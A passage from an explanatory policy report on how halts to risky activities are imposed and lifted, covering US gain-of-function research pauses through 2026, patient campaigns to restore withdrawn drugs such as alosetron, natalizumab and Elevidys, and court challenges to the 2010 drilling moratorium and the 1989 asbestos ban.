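NIH explained to researchers that the 2024 policy merged four earlier ones, including P3CO. Lipsitch, long a critic of the government's approach, gave the policy an A minus. He told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times* that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance, but regretted that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects.

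Agencies and universities had a year to prepare for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order to have the policy, which had taken years to write, revised or replaced within 120 days. Later that week Schor (2025), in *EO for Improving Safety and Security of Biological Research*, told NIH's own scientists that the order superseded the agency's implementation of the policy.

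The White House order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for a new halt to federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research", at least until the replacement policy was complete. The condition was again procedural, but the halt was much wider than the one in 2014. It could apply to research on any infectious agent or toxin that involved any of seven kinds of outcome, including greater harm, easier spread and resistance to treatment, if the research could have serious consequences for society.

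The order allowed agency heads to make exceptions, which they had to report to the White House science office. In June, NIH announced in its *Implementation Update* (2025) that it would not accept requests for exceptions. It also gave every institution with NIH funding until the end of the month to search the institution's own projects for work that met the definition.

By late July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. At least 22 concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C. The group said most of these studies used common techniques to learn how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system, and some aimed to weaken it. It also cited a *Washington Post* report that NIH's deputy director had added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies to the list after the agency's reviewers judged them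 safe. NIH had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension.

Treatment Action Group advocates for this research, but opponents of gain-of-function work also criticised the list, complaining that it included bacteria and fungi that posed little risk to the public (Reason, 2025). Lipsitch had cautiously welcomed the order in May, when other experts were already calling its wording vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In July, the American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations to protest against the suspensions.

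The 2014 pause affected at most a few flu and coronavirus laboratories, and the government exempted some of them. The 2025 halt used a broad definition without exemptions, which led researchers on an ordinary but deadly disease, and the patients' groups that support them, to oppose it. The definition also somewhat weakened support among people who had wanted a halt for years, but the pushback did not end the halt.

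### The ban of July 2026

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), was due in early September 2025 and came out on 20 July 2026. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* described this as the first explicit prohibition. Projects that could meet the definition can still receive money, but only after an independent body has reviewed them to make sure they are not prohibited and has made a recommendation.

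| | 2014 funding pause | P3CO, from December 2017 | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any pathogen likely to spread widely and cause serious disease in people | Any biological agent that can harm people, animals, plants or the environment |
| Effect on covered research | No new funding | Review by HHS before funding | Funding ban, with outside review of borderline projects |
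| Who decides whether a project is covered | Funding agency, after consulting the scientist | Funding agency | Scientist, institution and funding agency, subject to outside audit |
| Special treatment for urgent work | Exemption by the agency head | No separate route | Faster review, within 30 days |

The policy is meant to fix P3CO's main weakness. Scientists who apply for federal money must declare in writing whether their project could be dangerous gain-of-function research, and an official at their institution must certify the application. The review body may audit up to 25% of the declarations that a project is not covered. An institution can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false declaration. The body must also publish a yearly report of its recommendations, which partly addresses Lipsitch's complaint about the 2024 policy.

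But the line between banned and permitted research may be hard to draw. A banned project has a "substantial risk" of producing one of the listed outcomes, while a borderline one "could potentially" produce it. In both cases the consequences for society must also be serious enough, and a footnote allows them to be weighed against the project's contribution to vaccines and treatments. Much will therefore depend on how the review body interprets these words. ASM warned that shutting down research in such broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued for investing in safer facilities and training instead.

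### The position in late 2026

The 2025 suspension remains in force even though the new policy has been published. The executive order set the suspension to last "at least" until the policy was complete, and the policy extends it until agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) confirmed that the suspension will end at that point. The government has thus added steps to a procedural condition, which is easy to do when the same people write the condition and decide whether they have met it.

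When the suspension ends, the borderline projects will go to review. Banned research will still get no federal money, because the ban sets no conditions for lifting it. The government only has to review the policy at least every four years.

Agencies had until 18 October to create the review body and until 17 November to issue guidance for institutions. However, another passage in the policy allows 180 days for agency guidance, which would move that deadline to mid-January 2027. In November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a tracker of research rules, still listed the flagged projects as paused and advised institutions to watch for guidance. By early December, ASPR had announced only that a federally funded research centre would administer the review body, with details to follow. The suspension had by then lasted 19 months from the date of the order, about half as long as the pause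 that began in 2014.

A later president can also withdraw the ban without asking Congress, so the Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* urged Congress to put the president's policy into law. It would also take a statute to cover research that the government does not fund. The United States has no overarching federal law on laboratory safety, and privately funded research is mostly outside the existing rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). Under the 2026 policy, institutions that take federal money must report any such work they do with other funds. Institutions that take none can continue the work, with only a warning that it may be harder to get federal money later.

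## Patients and consumers who want the product back

Scientists lost grants in the halts on gain-of-function research. Withdrawing a product instead provokes the people who use it, many of whom are convinced that it helps. Users have won back several products, usually with new limits on who can have them.

### How users press their case

People who want a product back may form a group for that purpose or rely on an existing charity for their disease, which may take money from the manufacturer. In the United States they can write to the FDA and to members of Congress, and they can speak at public meetings of the FDA's advisory panels, where outside experts vote on questions from the agency. The FDA usually follows the experts' advice but doesn't have to. If a company made the decision to withdraw the product, customers can complain to it directly, as ChatGPT users did in 2025 until OpenAI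 restored its GPT-4o model.

Patients and consumers who want a product back rely mostly on personal testimony. Testimony can show how badly a disease affects people and how much risk they would accept for relief, but it is poor evidence that a drug works, because many patients also improve on a placebo. In *Testimony Concerning Alosetron (Lotronex)*, Public Citizen's Wolfe (2004) cited a review of 27 trials of treatments for irritable bowel syndrome, in which the median placebo response was 47%. Testimony also tends to come from people who did well, because patients whom the drug killed cannot testify, although their relatives sometimes do.

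A regulator has several options between a ban and unrestricted sale. It can add warnings, limit a drug to the sickest patients, allow only registered doctors to prescribe it, or require every patient to join a registry that tracks side effects. It can also keep a drug off the market but let some patients have it as an investigational drug, under research rules. About 3,000 people received the diabetes drug phenformin this way after its withdrawal, and about 1,000 received the stomach drug cisapride, according to Public Citizen. But the FDA can't make a company sell a drug, so patients also need a willing manufacturer.

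### The withdrawal of alosetron

Irritable bowel syndrome is a common, long-lasting condition that is mild for most people and disabling for a few. In February 2000 the FDA approved alosetron, which Glaxo Wellcome sold as Lotronex, for women whose main symptom was diarrhoea. It was the first drug aimed specifically at the condition, and an estimated 275,000 patients took it in less than ten months.

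In the main trials before approval, three of 832 patients on alosetron developed ischaemic colitis, bowel damage caused by reduced blood flow, compared with none of 700 on a placebo. The drug could also cause constipation severe enough to block or rupture the bowel. Horton (2001), the editor of the *Lancet*, writes in his commentary *Lotronex and the FDA* that the FDA had asked Glaxo for a year-long study of the colitis risk, and Glaxo had agreed. By June the agency knew of eight more cases of colitis and seven of serious constipation. It responded with a leaflet telling women to stop taking the drug if their abdominal pain got worse. FDA scientists objected that this was impractical because abdominal pain is a main symptom of the condition the drug treats.

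In November, FDA staff concluded that no safety plan could prevent all deaths. Glaxo had proposed watching for constipation as an early warning, but only nine of the 49 patients with colitis had complained of it at the time. In a memo quoted in Public Citizen's *Letter on Dangers of Alosetron (Lotronex)*, the staff also predicted that restricted distribution would "only decrease the number of patients exposed".

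Woodcock (2000), the head of the FDA's drug centre, later told patients in *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* that FDA managers had nevertheless offered Glaxo restricted distribution as an alternative to withdrawal. Glaxo refused and withdrew Lotronex on 28 November. By then the FDA had reports of 49 cases of colitis and 21 of severe constipation, and at least five people had died after taking the drug.

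Glaxo's reason was commercial, according to the sociologists Davis and Abraham, who obtained internal FDA documents and interviewed officials. They found that the plan Glaxo rejected was close to the one under which it brought the drug back in 2002. The physician Howard Brody described their work in *The "Emergent Patient-Industry Complex" and Regulatory Capture* (2011).

### The campaign for alosetron

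Patients sent the FDA many emails in a campaign that, according to Brody, two groups had started. Glaxo was openly the main funder of one, the International Foundation for Functional Gastrointestinal Disorders. The other, the Lotronex Action Group, appeared to be independent. An FDA official told Davis and Abraham he suspected that industry was backing it, but nobody proved a connection.

Congress was also pressing the FDA, and by spring 2001 the agency was discussing terms for the drug's return with the company, which had merged to become GlaxoSmithKline. Horton accused senior officials of settling these terms in private and excluding staff who had raised concerns. GlaxoSmithKline denied there was a back channel and said scientists on both sides were looking for a way to treat suitable patients and manage the risk.

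Most of the discussion at the public hearing in April 2002 was testimony from patients who said alosetron had transformed their lives. Nobody who had nearly died of colitis spoke. The advisers had much more evidence of harm than in 2000, including a trial in which 10 of 1,819 women on the drug developed colitis within 24 weeks. The FDA's epidemiologists used that trial to estimate a risk of about 1 in 182 over that period. Glaxo's latest estimate was 1 in 700. The FDA's figure was three times as high when converted to a yearly rate.

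The advisers recommended a restricted return, and the FDA approved it on 7 June 2002. Only women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant disease who had not improved on conventional treatment could take the drug. Doctors had to enrol in a prescribing programme, and patients and doctors signed agreements about the risks. Fewer than 5% of irritable bowel syndrome cases are severe, and only some of those involve mainly diarrhoea, according to FDA (2002). By March 2002, the agency had received reports of 84 cases of colitis and 113 of serious constipation. Of these patients, 45 had needed surgery and four had died.

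The decision divided medical opinion. In September 2002 the journalist Ray Moynihan asked in the title of a *BMJ* article whether alosetron was a victory for patients' rights or a case of regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. In an editorial in the same journal, the French pharmacologist Michel Lièvre argued that the FDA had failed in its mission by letting such a dangerous drug back on the market. Davis and Abraham later extended the idea of capture to an alliance of patients and industry. They argued that testimony had taken the place of missing research, because Glaxo had avoided the further studies the FDA requested.

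### What happened after alosetron returned

The drug went back on sale in November 2002, and far fewer people took it than before. GlaxoSmithKline estimated that 9,365 patients received it in a little over a year. There were eight reports of colitis, or 0.85 per 1,000 patients, compared with 0.31 per 1,000 before the withdrawal. Wolfe cited this as evidence that the programme had failed, though he acknowledged that stricter reporting rules could explain part of the increase. He also noted that 20% of the doctors prescribing the drug had not enrolled, and that 20% of patients did not meet all the criteria for taking it. GlaxoSmithKline was concerned that doctors were prescribing too little, and asked the FDA to loosen the rules.

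*Ischemic colitis and complications of constipation associated with the use of alosetron* (2010) covers a longer period, from November 2002 to June 2008, during which 29,072 patients took the drug. For every 1,000 patient-years of treatment, there were 0.95 cases of colitis and 0.36 of serious constipation, similar to the rates before the withdrawal. The FDA staff had been right that restrictions would mainly reduce the number of people exposed.

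But none of the confirmed cases in that study led to surgery or death. If they had been as severe as those reported by March 2002, about four operations would have been likely, assuming each prescription lasted a month. Doctors and patients may therefore have learned to stop the drug sooner. The comparison is inexact because the earlier figures came from unreviewed reports, and people are more likely to report severe cases. The later study also counted only cases that met agreed definitions. Wolfe had described one patient in the restricted programme who had exploratory surgery for a blocked bowel.

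Tong, Nicandro and colleagues (2013) found in *A 9-year evaluation of temporal trends in alosetron postmarketing safety* that colitis continued at about one case per 1,000 patient-years through 2011. In 2016 the FDA made training for prescribers voluntary and stopped requiring a sticker on each prescription. It ended the rest of the programme in 2023, according to *A Review of Pharmacologic and Non-Pharmacologic Therapies*, but kept the warnings. The agency explained in *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* that it had seen no increase in severe outcomes and that the number of patients taking the drug was still falling. Because other treatments were available, it did not expect use to rise once the programme ended. Wolfe had predicted in 2002 that the FDA would have to ban alosetron again, but it did not.

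### Natalizumab

Multiple sclerosis, in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord, can leave people unable to walk. The FDA approved natalizumab to treat it in November 2004, and Biogen Idec and Elan sold the drug as Tysabri. They suspended sales on 28 February 2005, after three trial patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection that usually kills or severely disables. Two of the three died. The FDA also stopped the clinical trials.

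Researchers re-examined trial participants and found no further cases of PML. The FDA let a trial resume in February 2006, and in March it asked its advisers whether to allow sales. More than 40 patients came to the hearing, mostly to support the drug, according to Wray, in *PR View*. Barbara Crooks, who used two canes or a wheelchair, said she would accept the risk because the drug was the most effective treatment she had had. The husband and daughter of Anita Smith, who had died in a trial, testified against the drug. They said her disease had been mild and nobody had told them the drug could kill her, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA Takes Another Look at MS Drug* (2006).

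The natalizumab panel had stronger evidence of benefit than the alosetron panel. Natalizumab appeared to be about twice as effective as the other drugs for multiple sclerosis, and scientists put the risk of PML at about 1 in 1,000. But FDA staff wrote that it was unclear which patients should accept that risk, according to Psychiatric Times. The panel voted 12–0 for returning the drug to the market with restrictions, though its chairman, Karl Kieburtz, warned that more deaths were likely. The panel also voted 7–5 against reserving the drug for patients who had tried others without success, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Backs Biogen Drug* (2006).

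The FDA was stricter than its panel when it allowed sales again on 5 June 2006. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* (2006) described the drug as meant for patients who had not responded well to other treatments or could not tolerate them. Patients could not combine it with other drugs that affect the immune system. Patients, doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres all had to register with a programme called TOUCH. Patients needed a brain scan before starting, then check-ups after three months, after six months and every six months after that. FDAnews (2006) reported that the agency acknowledged people would continue to die from using the drug.

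Use of Tysabri grew, unlike use of alosetron. By August 2023, TOUCH had recorded 116,752 patients treated in the United States and 246 confirmed cases of PML, or 2.1 per 1,000. This was about twice the estimate the panel had used, which was based on only three cases and was compatible with a true risk of up to almost 3 per 1,000. Patients had also taken the drug for longer by then. The rate rose until 2015 and then levelled off, according to Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri Presented at CMSC* (2024), which reported an analysis by researchers from Biogen and a statistical software company.

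*Replicating Safety Signals for Natalizumab Treatment in Multiple Sclerosis Patients* (Başoğlu, Reifferscheid and colleagues, 2026) reports that doctors worldwide had confirmed more than 900 cases by the same date, most of them in Europe. European regulators generally reserve natalizumab for patients who have tried another treatment, and require yearly brain scans.

In 2006 nobody could predict who would get PML. Doctors can now measure antibodies to the JC virus, which causes it. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) estimates the risk at about 1 in 10,000 for patients who test negative, but 1 in 113 for those with high antibody levels after two to four years of treatment. It cites survival rates of 70% or more, though many survivors have lasting disabilities. The review also found that a newer drug, ocrelizumab, works about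 as well with a far lower risk of PML. If ocrelizumab had been available in 2006, the case for bringing natalizumab back would have been much weaker.

### Rofecoxib, which stayed off the market

Rofecoxib, which Merck sold as Vioxx, was a painkiller used mainly for arthritis. Merck withdrew it worldwide at the end of September 2004, after a trial found that it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes. The drug had earned about $2.5 billion in 2003 and had far more users than alosetron or natalizumab.

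In February 2005 an FDA panel spent three days discussing rofecoxib and two similar painkillers that were still on sale, Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra. According to California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends COX-2 Inhibitors Remain on Market*, the panel voted 17–15 to let rofecoxib return, 31–1 to keep Celebrex and 17–13 to keep Bextra. The panel thought rofecoxib was the most dangerous of the three and needed tight restrictions.

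Ten of the advisers had ties to drug companies, and nine of them voted for rofecoxib's return. Without those ten, the panel would have opposed rofecoxib by 14 to 8 and Bextra by 12 to 8, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. This doesn't prove that money changed their votes, since companies may hire people who already think well of their drugs. But the panel's small majority gave Merck little protection if it resumed sales. In April the FDA had Bextra taken off the market despite the panel's vote.

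Merck had said during the meeting that it might consider bringing rofecoxib back if the FDA decided that the benefits of this class of painkillers outweighed the risks for some patients, according to KFF Health News' *Return of Vioxx to Market Is Possible, Merck Says*. The company never brought it back. Lawsuits over rofecoxib produced documents showing that Merck had misrepresented study results to play down the drug's risks, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2020), a health law centre at Harvard. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the American claims.

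Another company, Tremeau Pharmaceuticals, later tried to revive rofecoxib for a small group of patients. The FDA was willing to consider the drug again, but its permission was not enough to bring it back. In November 2017 the FDA gave Tremeau's version orphan status, which offers incentives to develop treatments for rare diseases, for joint pain caused by haemophilia. Tremeau began a trial in June 2021 and ended it in September 2022 because too few people had joined. Only two patients enrolled, according to Tremeau's *Rofecoxib Efficacy and Safety Evaluation Trial in Hemophilic Arthropathy*. NeurologyLive reported that the FDA had also let the company proceed with a migraine programme in June 2022.

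### Why two drugs returned and one did not

| | Alosetron | Natalizumab | Rofecoxib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Irritable bowel syndrome, disabling for a few | Multiple sclerosis, often disabling | Mainly arthritis pain |
| Alternatives when the halt began | No other drug aimed specifically at the condition | Other drugs, about half as effective | Similar painkillers, and older ones |
| Main danger | Bowel damage | A rare brain infection | Heart attacks and strokes |
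| Manufacturer's position | Refused restricted sale, then accepted it | Sought to return within about a year | Considered returning, but never did |
| Time until the FDA allowed sales again | 18 months | 15 months | Never returned |

Disease severity only partly explains which drugs returned. Multiple sclerosis is a strong case for accepting a dangerous drug, but irritable bowel syndrome does not kill, and severe arthritis can be just as disabling. Both drugs that returned were for patients whom other treatments had failed, so the FDA could weigh the risk against what life was like for the worst-affected patients rather than for the average patient.

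The availability of substitutes fits all three cases better. Patients who lost rofecoxib could switch to Celebrex or an older painkiller, even if some found these less effective. Patients who lost alosetron had no comparable drug, and those who lost natalizumab had only weaker ones. Having fewer alternatives gave patients more reason to campaign for a drug's return and regulators more reason to consider it.

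Lawsuits alone do not keep a drug off the market. Anita Smith's family was suing the makers of natalizumab when the companies asked to sell it again. Merck, which made rofecoxib, faced thousands of claims. Heart attacks are also common among the older people who take arthritis drugs, so if rofecoxib had returned, it would have been hard to tell which ones it had caused. PML, the brain infection linked to natalizumab, is rare and recognisable, and a registry can track it.

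The manufacturers' interests also mattered. Biogen and Elan could profit from a small market, since they expected that 100,000 Americans might want a drug costing about $23,500 a year. For Merck, even limited sales of rofecoxib would have carried a large legal risk. Three cases can't show which factor was decisive, especially as the drug with the best substitutes also had the most lawsuits. But the number of former users wasn't decisive, because rofecoxib had the most and did not return.

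### Saccharin and the lack of a substitute

In March 1977 the FDA announced it would ban the sweetener saccharin, after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats fed large amounts of it. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, prohibited food additives that cause cancer in animals, however small the risk to people. The agency therefore had little room to compromise, so saccharin's defenders turned to Congress. The diet food industry paid for newspaper advertisements ridiculing the doses given to the rats, and dieters and people with diabetes sent their representatives a huge number of letters.

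That November, Congress passed a law blocking the ban for 18 months while researchers studied the risk further. Products containing saccharin had to carry a cancer warning. Congress repeatedly extended the block, and the ban never took effect. The FDA formally dropped its proposal in 1991. Scientists later concluded that the tumours in rats arose through a process that does not apply to humans, and in 2000 the US government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens. Congress then repealed the warning requirement.

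The consumers were therefore probably right about the danger, although the evidence that settled the question came long after they had won. The earlier ban on another sweetener, cyclamate, suggests why they fought so hard. The FDA banned cyclamate in 1969 after rat studies, and the ban is still in force. Consumers could switch to saccharin then, but in 1977 the American market had no other calorie-free sweetener, so banning saccharin would have taken away diet drinks as people knew them.

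### Six days without Elevidys

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles of young boys and usually kills them by early adulthood. The FDA approved it for four- and five-year-olds in 2023 and for most other patients aged four and over in 2024. Before the second approval, the therapy's largest trial had missed its main goal, and Peter Marks, a senior FDA official, overruled reviewers who doubted that it worked.

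By June 2025, two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment with the gene therapy Elevidys, and its manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, had stopped supplying it for patients like them. In July a third death became public, this time in a trial of a different Sarepta gene therapy that used the same virus to deliver genes. On 18 July the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, arguing that there was no new danger for patients who could walk. Three days later it gave in, and shipments stopped on the evening of 22 July.

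Families protested, because boys with Duchenne lose muscle they can't regain. A boy who became unable to walk during a long halt might also lose his chance of treatment. On 28 July the FDA said Sarepta could resume supplying patients who could walk, while the halt continued for those who could not. It said the recent death in Brazil of an eight-year-old boy who had received Elevidys was not due to the drug.

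This explanation did not fully account for the change of course. The FDA had announced its investigation of the Brazilian case after the halt began, so clearing the drug in that case did not resolve the original concern about liver failure. But none of the three deaths that prompted the request involved a patient who could walk and had received Elevidys. The FDA had reason to treat patients who could walk differently from those who could not, and could have done so on 18 July.

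Vinay Prasad, who headed the FDA centre responsible for gene therapies, left the agency the day after the FDA allowed shipments to resume. Conservative commentators and patients' families had criticised him. He returned less than two weeks later, and the FDA did not stop shipments again. In November 2025, more than three months after sales resumed, the FDA set permanent restrictions by approving a label that limited Elevidys to patients aged four and over who can walk. The label also carried the FDA's strongest type of warning, for liver failure.

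European regulators faced much less pressure because Elevidys had never been on sale in the European Union, so they did not have to take it away from existing customers. In July 2025 their expert committee recommended against approving it because the trial had not shown that it improved movement.

### Whether pressure displaced evidence

People who support returning a drug to the market under restrictions argue that patients know things that trial results leave out. Patient Focused Medicines Development's *How patients’ voices can change drug approval* (2018) presents alosetron as an example of patients helping regulators to balance risks and benefits, and compares it to natalizumab. A person who can't leave the house because of incontinence, or who is losing the use of her legs, may reasonably accept a risk that a healthy official would refuse, but a complete ban takes away that choice.

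This argument is strongest for natalizumab. The drug had a large benefit, the companies and regulators had checked for more cases of PML, and patients knew it might kill them. The panel also heard from a bereaved family. The higher death toll that followed was a serious harm, but it came with long-term use by many more people, and the risk per patient stayed within the range consistent with the early cases.

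For alosetron, the critics have a better case. Patients could legitimately say how much risk they would take, but their stories could not show that the drug had caused their improvement, and in trials it did only modestly better than a placebo. No one knew which women were most likely to benefit or to be harmed. Horton and Wolfe both proposed keeping the drug available as an investigational treatment, which would have given the worst-affected women access while requiring Glaxo to collect better evidence. The low number of severe cases after 2002 weakens the claim that the drug's return was a disaster, but it does not show that normal sales were better than what Horton and Wolfe proposed.

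A restricted return also depends on who runs the restrictions. GlaxoSmithKline managed the alosetron programme while seeking more prescriptions, and Biogen and Elan managed TOUCH. Manufacturers know how their drugs are distributed and can pay for a registry, but they profit when more patients qualify. An independent registry could help regulators check whether doctors were following the rules and judge later requests to loosen them without relying on the manufacturer's data.

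## Producers and the courts

A producer that cannot persuade a regulator to lift a halt can ask a court to overturn it. In the United States, judges in these cases decide whether the agency followed the law and explained its reasons, not whether the technology is safe, so they may strike down a halt even when the danger is real. If rival companies agree to a halt, such as a joint pause by AI developers, that raises a separate question under competition law.

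### What a company has to show

The company first needs standing, which is the right to bring the case. Judge Kurt Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, listed its three elements: an injury, a link between that injury and the agency's action, and a good chance that a ruling would remedy the injury. A company that must stop selling something can usually show all three, while the people a halt protects can often show only a risk.

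A full case can take years, so the company may also ask for temporary relief. A preliminary injunction bars the agency from enforcing the halt until the court has decided the case. A stay suspends the agency's order, which has much the same effect. To get an injunction, a company must show that it is likely to win and that it faces harm that money could not later repair. It must also show that this harm outweighs the harm to the other side and that an injunction would not damage the public interest. Judge Martin Feldman applied this test to a halt on oil drilling in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al* (2010).

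The main ground for striking down a halt is that it is "arbitrary and capricious", a phrase from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. Judges may not replace the agency's judgement with their own, but they can reject a decision if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to count as expert opinion. Ignoring an obvious milder measure can be enough. Judges consider only the material the agency had when it decided, so government lawyers cannot supply better reasons afterwards.

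Some stricter statutes require "substantial evidence" for a halt, or require the agency to show that milder measures would fail. If the company wins, the court usually vacates (cancels) the halt and remands the matter to the agency for a new decision.

### The deepwater drilling moratorium

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 people and began a huge oil spill. President Obama gave the Interior Department 30 days to recommend safety measures. On 28 May, while oil was still pouring out, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, including 33 that already had permits.

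The drillers' suppliers challenged the moratorium in court. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which runs supply ships, sued on 7 June, and other shipping and shipyard companies soon joined. The plaintiffs together employed nearly 12,000 people, and some plaintiffs had already lost contracts. Feldman granted an injunction against the moratorium on 22 June, 25 days after it began.

Feldman objected mainly that the government's evidence did not support so broad a halt. Salazar's safety report described the risks of drilling in more than 1,000 feet of water, but the moratorium applied from 500 feet, a depth that appears nowhere in the report. The report did not analyze the dangers at the 33 permitted wells, and most of the rigs had passed inspection after the explosion. It also gave no timetable for installing new safety equipment, which might have justified a six-month halt. Feldman found no sign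 that Salazar had considered suspending individual rigs until each one met the new rules, although the regulations allowed this.

The process was also flawed. The report's summary implied that seven engineers chosen by the National Academy of Engineering had endorsed the recommendations. Five of them and three other experts publicly opposed a blanket moratorium. The draft they had reviewed proposed a halt only on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet, and officials later widened the proposal.

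Feldman was less convincing when he asked whether all aeroplanes are dangerous because one was. He acknowledged that nobody yet fully knew why the Deepwater Horizon had failed. If the cause was equipment that other rigs also used, those rigs could comply with the existing rules and still be unsafe. He conceded that compliance might be irrelevant if the rules were inadequate. The government could have defended a broad halt on this ground, but it did not make this argument in its order.

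### What the July order changed

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, refused on 8 July to reinstate the moratorium. Four days later Salazar replaced it with a new suspension that had nearly the same scope and length but a different justification. The new suspension covered most deepwater drilling and could last until 30 November, according to the department's explanation in the Los Angeles Times' *Gulf oil spill new moratorium explained* (2010).

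| | Order of 28 May 2010 | Order of 12 July 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| What defined the halt | Water deeper than 500 feet | The type of rig and blowout preventer, the device that seals a well in an emergency |
| Evidence | The 30-day safety report | New evidence on rig safety and on the industry's ability to contain a blowout and clean up a spill |
| Drilling that could continue | BP's relief wells | Emergency drilling and some low-risk operations |
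| Way out before the end date | None stated | A review that could identify conditions for resuming some drilling |

The new definition covered rigs with the kind of blowout preventer that had failed on the Deepwater Horizon, which tied the halt to a suspected cause of the accident. The review came from the Department of the Interior's *Secretary Salazar Issues New Suspensions to Guide Safe Pause on Deepwater Drilling*. According to a filing in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*, officials had also written a memo on the options two days before the order, which helped to answer the complaint that Salazar had considered no alternatives. In *Interior Hits the Pause Button Again*, the law professor Holly Doremus (2010) thought both courts had been wrong about the May order, and argued that the July order should survive even if they had been right.

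Feldman later held the department in contempt for evading his injunction. The Fifth Circuit reversed him in 2012 because the injunction had not clearly forbidden a new order. According to Legal Planet's *Fifth Circuit reverses Gulf of Mexico moratorium contempt ruling* (2012), Judge Jennifer Elrod dissented, arguing that the department had in practice continued the May moratorium. An agency that loses because of poor reasoning can therefore often try again with better reasons, unless the court's order rules that out.

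Salazar ended the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. The head of the offshore drilling agency had reported to him on safety, containment and spill response, and had recommended lifting it completely, according to the Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities*. The department now required each operator to show that it could get containment equipment promptly after a blowout, and each operator's chief executive to certify that the company complied with all regulations. The injunction had left a gap of only 20 days between the two orders, and companies had little reason to restart drilling then because Salazar had promised a new halt.

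### The 1989 asbestos ban

Asbestos is a heat-resistant mineral whose fibres cause cancer and lung disease when inhaled. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years preparing to ban it under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. In July 1989 it issued a rule to phase out almost all asbestos products in three stages, from August 1990 to August 1996. EPA estimated that the rule would save 148 to 202 lives and cost $450–800 million.

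The Fifth Circuit struck down most of EPA's asbestos rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, an October 1991 opinion by Judge Jerry Smith. EPA had issued the rule 27 months earlier. The first stage had been in effect for nearly 14 months, and the later stages never took effect.

The statute required EPA to control an unreasonable risk by the "least burdensome" means that would protect people adequately. Smith interpreted this to mean that EPA had to start with mild measures such as warning labels, work out their costs and benefits, and move to stricter ones only if those were not enough. A ban was the most burdensome measure and needed the strongest case. But EPA had compared its ban only with no further regulation. It had considered five versions of the ban, which differed only in their dates. It had not calculated how many lives stricter workplace rules would save, because it believed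 that no exposure to asbestos was safe. Smith replied that Congress had not required EPA to eliminate all risk.

He also found that EPA had ignored the dangers of substitutes. Engineers the agency had hired could not say whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would be safe in cars designed for asbestos ones. Manufacturers of plastic pipe, the likely replacement for asbestos-cement pipe, used vinyl chloride, which causes cancer.

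Cost also counted against the ban. By EPA's figures, banning asbestos-cement pipe would cost $43–76 million for each life saved, but this argument was weaker than it appeared because EPA had counted benefits only until 2000. Smith criticised the cut-off, pointing out that a 20-year-old worker would remain at risk for more than 30 years after it. Yet he still used the figures as evidence that the ban was unreasonable.

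The most serious procedural defect was that EPA adopted new exposure estimates, taken from similar kinds of work, after the public hearings closed. These estimates raised the number of deaths the rule would prevent from 120 to 168, and industry had no chance to question them. EPA had also refused to let companies cross-examine some of its witnesses, but Smith said this alone would not have been enough to overturn the rule.

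EPA could have fixed the procedural faults by reopening the hearings. Estimating the cost of every milder measure for dozens of products was a much larger task, and the agency did not attempt it. Rothschild (2024) wrote that EPA gave up trying to ban chemicals under the statute after the ruling, so lawyers long considered it a dead letter.

### The part of the ban that the court upheld

Smith upheld EPA's ban on new uses of asbestos and on asbestos products that nobody in the United States was still making or importing. Industry argued that a product nobody made posed no risk. Smith answered that the statute also covers substances that "will present" a risk, and that the danger would return if the product did. He added that anyone who found a valuable use could apply to EPA for an exemption. He had rejected the same argument for products still on sale, when EPA said that exemptions would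 help companies that could find no substitute.

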